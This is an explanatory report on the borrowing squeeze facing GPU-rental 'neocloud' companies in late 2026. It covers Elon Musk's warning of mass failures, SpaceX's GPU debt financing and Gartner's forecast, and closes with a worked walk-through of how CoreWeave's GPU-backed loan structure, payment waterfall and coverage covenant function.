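# Neocloud borrowing stress in 2026 and Elon Musk's warning of mass failures

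## What is a neocloud, and why does it borrow?

Neoclouds are companies that buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. In October 2026 they struggled to borrow. By late that month, the market for new high-yield bonds, the debt of companies with weaker credit ratings, had shut (Second Order by TKN, 2026). Nebius, one of the larger neoclouds, took a 364-day bridge loan from Citi, a short loan meant to be repaid with a later, longer one. On 25 October, Elon Musk wrote that more than 200 neoclouds could face "guppy-level death and consolidation" (Osmonbekov, 2026).

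These companies had plenty of customers. Revenue had more than doubled at CoreWeave and at Nebius, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda during 2026, according to GlobalData research summarized in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). Neoclouds need to borrow because they pay for chips and buildings long before customers pay to use them.

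### What it sells, and to whom

Neoclouds sell time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Customers can rent by the hour or reserve thousands of chips for years, and most bring their own software. *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026), a report from the investment firm Contrary, found that by June 2026 the most popular purchase was "bare metal", a machine with nothing extra installed. (Margulies runs a compute company, so the report draws on a seller's knowledge and may reflect a seller's interests.) One supplier's bare metal is hard to tell from another's, and nothing in it ties a customer to the original supplier.

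Neoclouds rent to start-ups, research labs, ordinary businesses and hyperscalers, the very large technology companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Hyperscalers run their own clouds and compete for the same customers, but they rent from neoclouds because they cannot build fast enough. Burch and Margulies explain that hyperscalers prefer campuses of 100 megawatts or more, which need years of permits and new power lines, and pass over the small amounts of power available at old factories and bitcoin mines. A neocloud with a running site can sell them capacity now, and they will pay a premium for it, according to McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves*. Other customers often choose neoclouds for their lower prices. Verdict, a business news site, puts neoclouds' rates at between a half and a seventh of the hyperscalers'.

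Google and Meta can pay for data centers out of advertising revenue, but a neocloud has only its rents, with no other income if demand for computing falls or interest rates rise. The difference has narrowed because AI spending now strains Google and Meta too. Osmonbekov notes that Meta reported free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion in October 2026, though Meta can still borrow against its advertising business.

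A data-center landlord, such as Applied Digital or TeraWulf, owns the building and the power connection and leases them to a tenant, which brings the chips. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* describes one such lease, at a former bitcoin mine in Ward County, Texas. The owner, Ionic Digital, came out of the bankruptcy of Celsius Mining. In October 2025 it leased 234 megawatts to the neocloud Nscale for ten and a half years. The lease totals about $1.95 billion, and Nscale is responsible for taxes, insurance and upkeep. Nscale announced that it would install about 104,000 Nvidia GPUs there and supply the computing power to Microsoft.

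Most of the expense in that arrangement falls on the neocloud in the middle. The GPUs are Nvidia Blackwells, and a single one costs more than the average car, according to *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026). Even at $30,000 apiece, the chips would come to more than $3 billion, well above the landlord's rent for the whole decade. The chips also age faster than the building. Burch and Margulies report that lenders will write 15-year debt on data centers and power projects, but that GPUs are too short-lived for that.

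### The order of payments

A neocloud tries to sign a customer first, usually to a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. Lenders want this contract before they commit money because the customer's payments will repay the loan. Newcomers struggle to meet this requirement because many buyers will not sign until they have seen chips in a building, and the neocloud cannot buy chips or lease a building without a loan. Burch and Margulies say that few firms get a good contract as part of their first deal.

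The chips come next, and they are the largest single cost. In June 2026 a buyer could order new Nvidia servers with 10 to 20% down and receive them in 8 to 16 weeks. Finding a data center with power for them took far longer. Almost every shared data center in the United States and Canada was full, utilities were quoting four to seven years for a grid connection, and makers of gas turbines, the usual alternative to the grid, were quoting three to four years. Former bitcoin miners do well in the business because they already have power. If the servers arrive before the electricity does, the neocloud pays interest on machines that earn nothing. At 9% a year, the interest on $100 million of idle servers is $750,000 a month.

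A customer starts paying rent only after the machines are running and it has accepted them. Nscale signed its Ward County lease in mid-October 2025 and planned its first deliveries to Microsoft for the third quarter of 2026, more than eight months later, even though the site already had power connected.

One late payment of this kind would be a nuisance, but a firm that keeps growing faces the problem every year. Suppose a block of GPUs costs $100 million to buy, rents for $40 million a year and costs $14 million a year to run, leaving $26 million a year in cash. The firm starts renting out each block the year after buying it. It buys one block in its first year, two in its second and four in its third.

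| Year | Blocks earning rent | Cash from those blocks | Spent on new blocks | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | 1 | $26 million | $200 million | $174 million |
| 3 | 3 | $78 million | $400 million | $322 million |

Every chip in the table is in use once installed, but the firm still has to raise $596 million from outside over three years, and the amount it needs rises each year. If it stopped buying chips, the seven blocks would bring in $182 million a year and it could start repaying its lenders.

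A neocloud cannot always stop, because it may have sold capacity it has not yet built. Such sales are called backlog, meaning revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the firm has not yet earned. CoreWeave ended June 2026 with $104 billion of backlog and $5.5 billion of cash, according to Osmonbekov. Martina Raveni, a GlobalData analyst quoted by Gibson, says that turning backlog into revenue takes tens of billions of dollars of building, most of it on credit, and that "if lenders pull back, the backlog may not be delivered". A signed contract therefore increases both the revenue a neocloud expects and the amount it needs to borrow.

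### Four sources of money

Shareholders are the most patient source of money, since they receive no interest and the firm has no date by which it must repay them. In exchange, the existing owners give up part of the company, and the lower the share price, the more they give up. CoreWeave's shares had fallen 38% in October when Tiarsmith published *Musk Predicts "Guppy-Level Death" For Neocloud Companies As CoreWeave Stock Falls 38%* on 26 October 2026. After such a fall, a company must issue about 60% more shares to raise the same sum. Some shareholders are also suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to neoclouds and invests in them, which helps them borrow. Raveni warns that, because of these ties, a slump in AI demand could hit chip makers, neoclouds, customers and lenders together.

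Neoclouds fund much of their chip buying with secured loans. A neocloud usually sets up a separate subsidiary, called a special-purpose vehicle, to hold one set of GPUs and the related customer contract, and the subsidiary borrows the money. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take control of it and collect the rent themselves. The neocloud gets a lower interest rate but can't use those assets for anything else.

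Unsecured bonds are backed only by the company's promise to repay. The company can spend the money as it likes, including on down payments and construction before its chips bring in revenue, and it pays a higher interest rate in return. A convertible bond is a variant that the holder can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Holders accept less interest in return for that option, and existing shareholders give up some of the gain if the share price rises.

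Customers can also pay early. Microsoft agreed to prepay 20% of its five-year, $9.7 billion contract with the neocloud IREN, or about $1.9 billion. The prepayment bears no interest, but the neocloud spends it at the start and must then serve the customer for years on smaller payments. Only a rich customer can offer this, and doing so gives it more bargaining power over the price. Hyperscalers sometimes help without handing over cash. Measured AI notes that the big customers at the end of the chain increasingly guarantee the obligations of the neoclouds and landlords below them, which tenants in ordinary commercial property never do.

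### The language of credit

A few terms from the bond and loan markets describe what all this costs. The figures in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | The yearly return a buyer earns at a bond's current price. It rises when the price falls. | A bond that will pay $109 in a year yields 9% to someone who buys it for $100, and almost 15% to someone who buys it for $95. |
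| Basis point | A hundredth of a percentage point. | On a $1 billion loan, 25 basis points come to $2.5 million a year. |
| Spread | The interest a borrower pays above a benchmark rate. | A borrower who pays 9% when the benchmark is 4% pays a spread of 500 basis points. |
| SOFR | The US overnight lending rate, which most floating-rate loans follow. | A loan at SOFR plus 400 basis points costs 8% when SOFR is 4%, and 9% when SOFR is 5%. |
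| Credit rating | An agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) and above is investment grade; everything below is high yield, or "junk". | BBB- is the tenth step down from the top of the scale. BB+, the eleventh, is junk. |
| Secured and unsecured debt | Debt with a claim on named assets, and debt backed only by the borrower's promise to pay. | A failed firm owes $60 million secured on its GPUs and $40 million unsecured. The GPUs fetch $70 million and nothing else is left. The secured lender gets all $60 million back; the unsecured lenders share $10 million, or 25 cents on the dollar. |

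Burch and Margulies report that in June 2026 established neoclouds were borrowing at about 9% and newcomers at 11% or more. The difference matters because GPU rental leaves little profit to cover interest. McKinsey cites reports of a gross margin between 14 and 16%, after staff, power and the yearly loss in the chips' value but before interest. If the $100 million of chips in the invented block above lose their value evenly over five years, $6 million of the $40 million rent remains, or 15%.

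Suppose the firm borrows the whole cost of the block and repays it in five equal yearly payments. At 9% interest, each payment is $25.7 million, slightly less than the $26 million the block brings in each year. The payment rises to $27.1 million at 11% and $29.8 million at 15%, both more than the block brings in. In practice, lenders advance less than the full cost, which makes the payments smaller, and the chips may keep earning after the loan is repaid. Nvidia's H100 chips, a model about four years old, still rented for around $2.00 an hour in June 2026. Much of a neocloud's profit may therefore come in those later years, which are the least certain part of the plan. McKinsey doubts whether ordinary businesses will want enough AI computing to fill the older machines.

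### How many there are

No one keeps a register of neoclouds. Musk's figure of more than 200 is close to the best-known count, by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In November 2025, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) listed 209 providers, up from 124 in October 2024. But that list covers everyone who rents out GPUs, including hyperscalers and marketplaces that match buyers with sellers and own few or no chips. It reviewed 84 of the 209 and awarded medals to 37, including Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's clouds.

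Narrower definitions give much shorter lists. *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers* (Attwood, 2025) counts only firms that rent out GPUs and sell no traditional cloud services, and it examines 14 providers. The research firm Gartner rated 17 suppliers of AI cloud infrastructure in July 2026, including hyperscalers as well as CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Lambda and Nscale, according to *AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft Top Gartner's Cloud AI Infrastructure List For 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes data-center capacity, so it names Core Scientific, which mostly houses other companies' chips and which many would call a landlord.

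The small end of the market also changes quickly. Burch and Margulies found a shoemaker (Allbirds), a whiskey importer, a recruitment website and a television production company among the recent entrants. They describe a market with a few large firms that absorb most of the capital, many beginners and almost no firms in between. The number of companies is therefore a poor guide to the money at stake, since lenders could lose less if a hundred beginners closed than if one large firm failed.

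Expectations for neoclouds were high before the squeeze. In June 2026 Gartner (2026) forecast that they would take 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion, and advised companies to consider them alongside the hyperscalers. Synergy Research Group had been far more optimistic in April, with a growth rate of 58% a year that implies roughly $250 billion in 2030. The two firms are almost certainly measuring different things, because Synergy's figure of $9 billion for the last quarter of 2025 is equivalent to $36 billion a year, already about two-thirds of what Gartner forecasts for neoclouds in 2030.

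On 14 October Gartner predicted that more than 80% of neoclouds would stop operating independently by 2030, as Dina (2026) reported in *AI infrastructure spending*. This is compatible with the June forecast, since the few remaining companies could collect the whole $53 billion.

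## What did Musk say, and what was it based on?

Musk made his prediction on X on Sunday, 25 October 2026, when he replied "Pretty much" to the investor Chamath Palihapitiya. According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk predicts mass extinction for AI cloud companies*, Palihapitiya had argued that neoclouds were badly funded and badly organized, and he expected unused computing capacity to become a problem in 2027.

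Stanciuc (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt*, reprints the rest of the post. Musk wrote that in the previous few weeks debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" to any business without "substantial revenue independent of AI data centers". His rocket company, SpaceX, had nevertheless "closed $40B of debt for GPUs". He attributed this to its investment-grade rating and its income from launches and from Starlink, its satellite internet service. He concluded that the "200+ neoclouds" would see "guppy-level death and consolidation". (Guppies are small aquarium fish that breed fast and die easily.) He expected a few to survive, "but not many".

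Musk added that SpaceX would not buy any of them. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns* that Musk also expected "a lot of stranded compute in partially complete data centers". He named no company that would fail and gave no date.

The post makes three claims:

- Credit is shut to companies without revenue outside AI data centers.
- The companies at risk number more than 200.
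- Few of them will survive.

The statement about credit describes the present, so the loans and bonds that neoclouds have or have not obtained since September can confirm or refute it. It is very broad, because "debt markets" includes unsecured bonds and loans secured on GPUs, and lenders can refuse one while offering the other. Taken literally, the statement also applies to landlords such as Applied Digital.

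If the number comes from SemiAnalysis's list, it is too high, because the list includes hyperscalers, which have plenty of other revenue and so don't fit Musk's description.

The prediction that few will survive is the hardest to test, because it has no deadline and because "death" and "consolidation" are different outcomes. Musk presented it as a consequence of the credit freeze, but a neocloud that cannot borrow can sometimes stop growing and cover its costs by renting out the capacity it already has. It is in trouble if it cannot refinance a loan that comes due, or if it still has to build capacity it has contracted to supply. How many firms fail depends on how long lenders refuse to lend and on what each firm has to repay or build in the meantime.

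### The $40 billion for SpaceX

The Financial Times had reported on 7 October that SpaceX was in talks to raise about $40 billion. Apollo Global Management, a large investment firm and private lender, was to lead the deal, and the asset manager Pimco was to provide some of the money. *Elon Musk predicts neocloud shakeout as credit for AI infrastructure dries up* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the reported split as about $10 billion in bank loans and $30 billion in investment-grade debt. *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips* (Hoffman, 2026) placed SpaceX between mature companies such as Google and start-ups such as OpenAI.

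On 22 October, three days before Musk's post, *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported expected interest rates of about 8.3% on the lowest-rated part of the deal and 7.75% on a safer part secured on chips. Both rates were far above what SpaceX had paid when it last sold bonds.

Musk's word "closed" was premature. Bloomberg reported that the two sides were still discussing the price, according to TechSpot. Lenders had committed the money, but SpaceX did not yet have it and expected the financing to close before the end of the year, according to its own filing of 26 October, as reported by Miller (2026) in *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players*.

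The filing also showed that SpaceX would lease the chips from Apollo, which buys Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs in batches and leases out each batch for five years to five years and three months. Each quarter, SpaceX pays 5% of the batch's cost plus fixed-rate interest on the balance still owed, so twenty payments cover the full cost in five years. On a $1 billion batch at an assumed rate of 8%, SpaceX would pay $70 million in the first quarter ($50 million of the cost and $20 million of interest) and $51 million in the twentieth.

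Saturn Funding Trust, a special-purpose vehicle, owns the chips and owes the debt. This is meant to keep the borrowing off SpaceX's balance sheet and protect its credit rating, according to *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资，就算是SpaceX也得支付“AI溢价”* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. SpaceX must still pay the rent unconditionally under the lease's "hell-or-high-water" clause. Its payments support the loan, as those of a neocloud's customer usually do.

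Investors bought the debt. On 20 November, Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced that they had priced about $44 billion of notes after enlarging the sale because of strong demand, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). BlackRock, Goldman's asset-management arm and clients of KKR made the anchor commitments. The largest part, about $25.2 billion, yielded 8.259%, while the average US investment-grade bond yielded about 5.95%. That difference amounts to roughly $580 million a year on the $25.2 billion, before SpaceX repays any of it. Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights told reporters that some clients were wary because SpaceX's earlier unsecured bonds had fallen sharply after their sale, and that the high spread was meant to attract traditional investors. In early December, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing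 Deal* (2026) reported an arrangement with Apollo that could reach $51.3 billion.

The sale supports part of Musk's account, since SpaceX, which has a good credit rating and other income, could still raise a very large sum. But even SpaceX paid extra for a deal tied to AI chips.

Musk said the chips would arrive in the first and second quarters of 2027, so the deal would have little effect on spending in the last quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* put SpaceX's additional capital spending in that quarter, apart from the deal, at up to $40 billion. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Closed $40 Billion in GPU Debt Financing* (2026) quotes Musk describing the new debt as "primarily callable". A borrower may repay callable debt early, and can replace it with cheaper debt if interest rates fall. Wheatley took Musk to mean that SpaceX expected to repay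 most of the new debt early, though the term means only that it has the right to do so.

### What Musk stood to gain, and what he could know

SpaceX competes with neoclouds for customers. It absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI, and sold shares to the public in June 2026. According to Stanciuc, AI brought in $7.56 billion of its $14.58 billion revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September. Much of the AI revenue is rent for computing power. Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). That is $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the AI revenue for the September quarter. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay another $920 million a month from October.

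Those contracts put SpaceX in the same business as CoreWeave and Nscale, though it also builds AI models and launches rockets. Anthropic has also committed tens of billions of dollars to Nscale and Lambda. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreement with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). A customer who believes that most neoclouds are about to fail has a reason to stay with SpaceX.

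SpaceX also competes with neoclouds for Nvidia's chips and lenders' money. If neoclouds cannot borrow, they order fewer GPUs, and investors who want to finance GPUs have fewer borrowers to choose from. The timing of the post also suited SpaceX, because its bankers were still arranging the $40 billion when Musk told the public that SpaceX was one of the few companies safe enough to lend to.

Musk's promise not to buy neoclouds makes it less likely that he was trying to lower the price of one he wanted to buy. SpaceX could still benefit if neoclouds failed, by taking on their customers or acquiring their chips and power contracts.

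But Musk was also unusually well placed to know what lenders were thinking, because SpaceX had just negotiated one of the largest chip financings ever arranged, during the weeks he was describing. A borrower in such talks learns what lenders fear and how fast their prices are changing. Some of SpaceX's lenders had experience of similar deals. Miller notes that Apollo had led a $36 billion financing with Blackstone that summer to buy GPUs and lease them to Anthropic, with the chip maker Broadcom backing the payments.

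His experience is weaker evidence about the firms that lenders turned away. SpaceX saw the terms for a large investment-grade company, and nothing in the post shows that Musk had seen those for a small neocloud with one data center. He cited no loan that a lender had refused. His remarks about credit deserve some weight as a report from inside the market, but his forecast for 200 other companies is a guess, since he probably had not read their accounts.

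### How investors and CoreWeave responded

Neocloud shares fell before the US market opened on Monday, 26 October. Reuters' *Musk's warning hits neocloud stocks as debt concerns mount* (2026) gives the losses as 4.5% for CoreWeave, 3.4% for Nebius and 3.3% for IREN. The landlords lost less, with Applied Digital and TeraWulf each down a little over 2% and Core Scientific down 1.7%. Few people trade before the market opens, so these prices show a first reaction rather than the day's result.

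The falls were modest given that Musk had forecast mass failures. Investors had been worrying about neocloud debt well before he wrote about it. CoreWeave's shares had already lost more than a third of their value that month, and its bonds and Nebius's had hit record lows.

A CoreWeave spokesperson responded the next day, saying, "The AI cloud market is not a monolith" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'*). The spokesperson said lenders distinguish speculative capacity from businesses that have their own technology, creditworthy customers, signed contracts and a record of delivery. CoreWeave described itself as one of these businesses and said it continued to see opportunities to finance its growth.

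CoreWeave has as obvious an interest in this answer as Musk has in his warning, and CoreWeave named no new loan in it. Musk thinks lenders want a borrower with income from outside AI, while CoreWeave thinks a borrower can depend entirely on AI if its customers are sound and have signed contracts. On either view, a neocloud that built a data center in the hope of finding tenants should be unable to borrow. One with a long contract from Microsoft should still be able to borrow, but only if CoreWeave is right.

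Musk and CoreWeave agree on more than their exchange suggests. CoreWeave did not deny that lenders were turning some neoclouds away, and Musk acknowledged that some neoclouds would survive.

### Gartner's forecast

Gartner published its own bleak forecast on 14 October, eleven days before Musk's post. News reports often mention the two together, but Gartner's reasoning is different. Gartner started from the cost of all AI data centers and considered whether they can earn enough to justify it.

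Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. To cover that spending and the cost of financing it, and to earn a 12% return on the money invested, data-center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030, according to Gartner (2026). It forecasts no more than $3.6 trillion from businesses and consumers. Less than half of that would go to companies that own much of the infrastructure, which leaves the owners with under $1.8 trillion, about a fifth of what they need. (Osmonbekov gives the requirement as $8.6 trillion, but Gartner's own figure is $8.5 trillion.)

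The large gap does not mean that owners will default on everything they cannot cover. The $8.5 trillion includes the 12% return, so a company that earns 5% may still repay its lenders in full, even though it disappoints its shareholders. Data centers that open in 2029 will also keep earning after 2030. Gartner warns neoclouds more directly about the market for rented AI computing. It expects that market to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, or about 38% a year, which it considers too slow for most providers to recover their investment before a new generation of chips replaces the current one. Hyperscalers can wait longer for their returns than neoclouds.

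Gartner concludes from this that cost pressure and a lack of differentiation will end the independence of more than 80% of neoclouds by 2030. Some reports, including one from Reuters, give the date as 2032. *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026), on the trade site IT-Online, reproduces the text of Gartner's release, which gives 2030. The release uses 2032 in two other estimates: that owners could have to write down more than $4 trillion of assets through 2032, and that the 12% return would arrive at the end of that year at the earliest.

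Like Musk, Gartner predicts that most neoclouds will not last as separate companies, and it gives a deadline, which he did not. Its forecast is not evidence that lenders had stopped lending in October, because weak profits and similar products could cause neoclouds to consolidate over four years even if all of them could borrow.

Gartner predicted that 80% of neoclouds would "cease independent operations", not that they would go bankrupt or "stop operating", as Osmonbekov put it. A neocloud that sells itself to a rival also ceases independent operations, so the forecast would be correct even if every one of that 80% found a buyer. The difference matters greatly to lenders, because a buyer will usually take on the neocloud's debts or repay them, and the GPUs keep running for the same customers. After a collapse, lenders have to recover their money from used chips and whatever contracts remain.

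## How does a loan against GPUs and a customer contract work?

CoreWeave replied to Musk that lenders would still finance a neocloud with signed contracts and creditworthy customers. Its own $3.1 billion loan of May 2026 is a good example, and CoreWeave had to publish most of the loan agreement. It calls the loan DDTL 5.0. In a delayed draw term loan (DDTL), lenders commit the full amount at the start and the borrower draws it in stages as it buys equipment.

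CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that a US company files after a major event, gives the main terms of the $3.1 billion loan. The interest rate is SOFR plus 4.50 percentage points. If SOFR were 4%, interest on the full amount would be about $264 million a year. The borrower also pays lenders 0.50% a year to keep undrawn money available, which is about $43,000 a day if it has drawn nothing. It had until the end of September 2026 to draw the money, and it must repay everything by 15 November 2031.

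CoreWeave (2026) announced that the $3.1 billion loan would pay for equipment dedicated to two customer contracts. It removed the customers' names from the public documents. Moody's rated the loan Ba2, two steps below investment grade, and Fitch rated it BB+, one step below. Banks led by Morgan Stanley and MUFG sold pieces of it to a wide group of investors, who can resell them. *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility*, an announcement from CoreWeave's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, describes this as the first GPU-backed loan sold publicly in this way.

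### The company that borrows

The borrower is CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, a special-purpose vehicle that CoreWeave owns through a chain of holding companies. Under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), the vehicle may do little besides supply computing power to the two customers. It may not form a joint venture or merge with another company, and it may borrow from others only within narrow limits.

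CoreWeave first had to put the contracts and the GPUs into this empty company. It had signed one of the two customer contracts and assigned it to the vehicle, and the vehicle is a direct party to the other contract. The vehicle can buy servers from a supplier or from CoreWeave. Servers from CoreWeave must have been in service for no more than six months, and almost all must have been used only for the customer they will continue to serve. The vehicle pays a price based on their depreciated cost, so CoreWeave cannot use the loan to sell old machines to its subsidiary at the price of new ones.

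The agreement also requires the vehicle to operate as a separate company, with its own bank accounts, books and invoices, and at least one outside director or manager approved by the lenders. Without this separation, if CoreWeave went bankrupt, a court might treat the two as one company and share the GPUs among all of CoreWeave's creditors. The outside director or manager usually has a vote on whether the vehicle itself files for bankruptcy, which makes it harder for CoreWeave to put the vehicle into bankruptcy too.

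The vehicle is legally separate from CoreWeave but still depends on it in practice. CoreWeave manages the vehicle's business under a services agreement, and the customers chose CoreWeave to run their machines. If CoreWeave collapsed, the vehicle would still own the servers but would need someone else to operate them.

### Drawing the money

To draw money, the vehicle sends the lenders a request at least five business days ahead. The request lists the servers, the purchase orders and the revenue expected from those servers under the customer contract.

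Lenders will advance up to 71.42% of the cost of the equipment and its installation, plus the fees for arranging the loan. At this percentage, called the advance rate, lenders provide $5 for every $2 from CoreWeave. Excluding fees, the vehicle needed about $4.3 billion of equipment to draw the full $3.1 billion, and CoreWeave had to find the other $1.2 billion elsewhere.

The agreement allows CoreWeave to borrow its share of the cost, so the money that protects the secured lenders from the first losses may come from investors who buy CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. If those investors stop buying, as they did in October 2026, a neocloud may be unable to use a secured loan that lenders are still willing to make, because it cannot pay its share.

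The servers must also meet several conditions before the lenders pay for them:

- The vehicle owns them, and they have arrived at the data center or somewhere close by.
- The rooms where they will run have power, and the site has contracts for enough power to last as long as the customer contract.
- The required insurance is in force.

For some later draws, the customer must also have confirmed in writing that it has accepted the machines. An email is enough.

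These conditions protect lenders from paying for servers that sit in a warehouse while the neocloud waits for electricity. If a delivery or a power connection is late, the lenders have not lent the money yet. CoreWeave bears the cost of the delay, since it may already have paid its supplier. It also risked losing the financing, because the lenders' commitment expired on 30 September 2026. Servers that arrived after that date were too late for this loan unless the lenders agreed to an extension.

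### Where the customers' money goes

The invented block of GPUs from the first section costs $100 million, rents for $40 million a year and costs $14 million a year to run. If a vehicle borrows $70 million of the $100 million at 9% and repays it in 60 equal monthly payments, each payment is about $1.45 million.

The customer pays its rent into an account in the vehicle's name. The vehicle normally manages the account, but the lenders' agent has a control agreement with the bank that lets it take over the account if the vehicle defaults. The vehicle must spend the money in a fixed order, often called a waterfall. In the example, $3.33 million of rent arrives in the first month.

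| Order | Who receives the money | First month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Landlords, power companies, insurers and tax authorities | $1.17 million |
| 2 | The lenders' agents, lawyers and rating agencies, for their fees | Ignored here |
| 3 | Lenders, for interest | $0.53 million |
| 4 | Lenders, for principal | $0.93 million |
| 5 | A reserve account, if it needs topping up | Nothing |
| 6 | A "cash trap" account, if either side has seriously breached a customer contract | Nothing |
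| 7 | CoreWeave, for managing the business, and any other costs | Part of the remaining $0.71 million |
| 8 | CoreWeave, as the owner | The rest |

Landlords and power companies are paid before the lenders because the machines earn nothing without a building and electricity. CoreWeave is paid last. It receives even its management fee only after the lenders have received their interest and principal, although it can recover its actual running costs at the first step.

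CoreWeave receives the final share only if the vehicle is not in default, has made its loan payment and has a full reserve. Otherwise the money stays in the vehicle. Lenders can therefore withhold a contract's profits from CoreWeave long before they try to seize anything.

The reserve must hold the next three months of interest and the next month of principal. This money can initially come from the loan itself.

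The interest on the loan moves with SOFR, but the rent in a long contract probably does not. A rise of one percentage point in SOFR would add $31 million a year to the interest on a $3.1 billion loan. The vehicle therefore had until mid-November 2026, 45 days after the drawing period ended, to hedge at least 95% of the expected debt. The hedge would typically be a swap, in which the vehicle pays a bank a fixed rate and receives the floating rate in return. With the hedge in place, the same rise in SOFR would cost the vehicle less than $2 million a year.

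Monthly repayments of principal began in October 2026. CoreWeave left the repayment schedule out of the public filing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the payments are equal or whether a larger sum is due on the last day. The vehicle might need a new loan to make a large final payment.

CoreWeave also owes a fee if it repays the loan within the first three years. In the first year, the fee is roughly all the interest lenders would have earned until 2031, discounted to its present value. It falls to 2% of the sum repaid in the second year and 1% in the third.

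### The coverage ratio

The vehicle must keep a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.35. This means the customers' payments, after running costs, must leave at least $1.35 for every dollar of interest and principal due in the same period.

| | At 9% interest | At 6% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Loan payments per year | $17.4 million | $16.2 million |
| Net contract cash needed for a ratio of 1.35 | $23.5 million | $21.9 million |
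| Ratio if the block brings in $26 million | 1.49 | 1.60 |

The block passes at either rate. In the first section, the firm borrowed the full $100 million, and the payments at 9% took nearly all of the $26 million. Most of the improvement comes from CoreWeave paying $30 million of the cost itself.

Cutting the interest rate from 9% to 6% saves only $1.2 million a year, because the vehicle repays an average of $14 million of principal every year whatever the rate. Spreading the loan over six years instead of five would save more, even at 9%, by lowering the payments to $15.1 million a year. But if the customer contract lasts five years, nobody has yet agreed to pay the rent in the sixth. With the five-year schedule, the interest rate would have to rise a little above 13% before the block failed the test.

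The covenant is meant to give lenders warning while the vehicle can still pay. If the customer in the 9% example cut its rent by just over 6%, the ratio would fall below 1.35 and the vehicle would breach the covenant. The vehicle could keep making its loan payments until the cut reached 21%. Between those two points, the lenders can stop payments to CoreWeave and negotiate while the loan still earns interest.

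CoreWeave can keep a breach from becoming a default by putting more money into the vehicle, which the agreement lets it count as income in the ratio. The added cash helps lenders, but a passing ratio may then show CoreWeave's willingness to pay rather than the health of the contract.

The ratio, which the vehicle calculates every month, also covers only the previous three months, so a customer that is about to run out of money does not affect it until the customer first misses a payment. It excludes any lump sum due on the final day. It also did not apply while the vehicle was still drawing the loan, which is when construction delays are most likely.

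### Three months without rent

Suppose the customer withholds its rent for three months because of a dispute over the machines, then pays everything it owes in the fourth. The vehicle's running costs stay the same during the dispute, and it still owes its lenders $4.36 million over any three months.

| End of month | Rent received that month | Net contract cash over three months | Coverage ratio |
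|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dispute | $3.3 million | $6.5 million | 1.49 |
| 1 | Nothing | $3.2 million | 0.73 |
| 2 | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| 3 | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| 4 | $13.3 million | $9.8 million | 2.26 |

A single missed month is enough to break the covenant. If the test covered a full year, one missed month would lower the ratio only from 1.49 to 1.30. The short period gives lenders an early warning, but it can also put a vehicle in breach over a temporary problem.

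Early in the loan, the reserve holds about $2.5 million, less than the $2.6 million needed for one month of running costs and loan payments. It is small because it covers three months of interest but only one month of principal, which is the larger part of each payment. Some of the reserve may also have to go to the landlord and the power company.

Over the three months, the vehicle needs $7.9 million. Once the reserve is empty, CoreWeave must supply the other $5.4 million. It must also refill the reserve, because the vehicle defaults if the reserve stays short for more than 15 business days. CoreWeave therefore funds the whole $7.9 million until the customer pays.

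For a $3.1 billion loan with the same proportions, the sum would be about $350 million. CoreWeave had $5.5 billion of cash at the end of June 2026, so it could have covered that once. Doing so would have been much harder if several large customers had paid late in the same month and CoreWeave had been unable to sell new bonds.

The same delay costs far less if it comes before the vehicle starts repaying principal. During the drawing period, the vehicle owes only interest, about $1.6 million for three months in the example, and has no required ratio to meet. A customer that is late to accept its machines in July is therefore a smaller problem for the vehicle than one that stops paying in December.

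### What lenders can claim

If the vehicle stops paying and CoreWeave does not rescue it, lenders can seek repayment from the vehicle's assets. They have a lien, a legal claim that comes ahead of other creditors' claims, on nearly everything the vehicle owns, including the servers, customer contracts and bank accounts. The lien prevents CoreWeave from selling the GPUs or using them as collateral for another loan. How much the lenders would recover depends largely on the GPUs' resale value.

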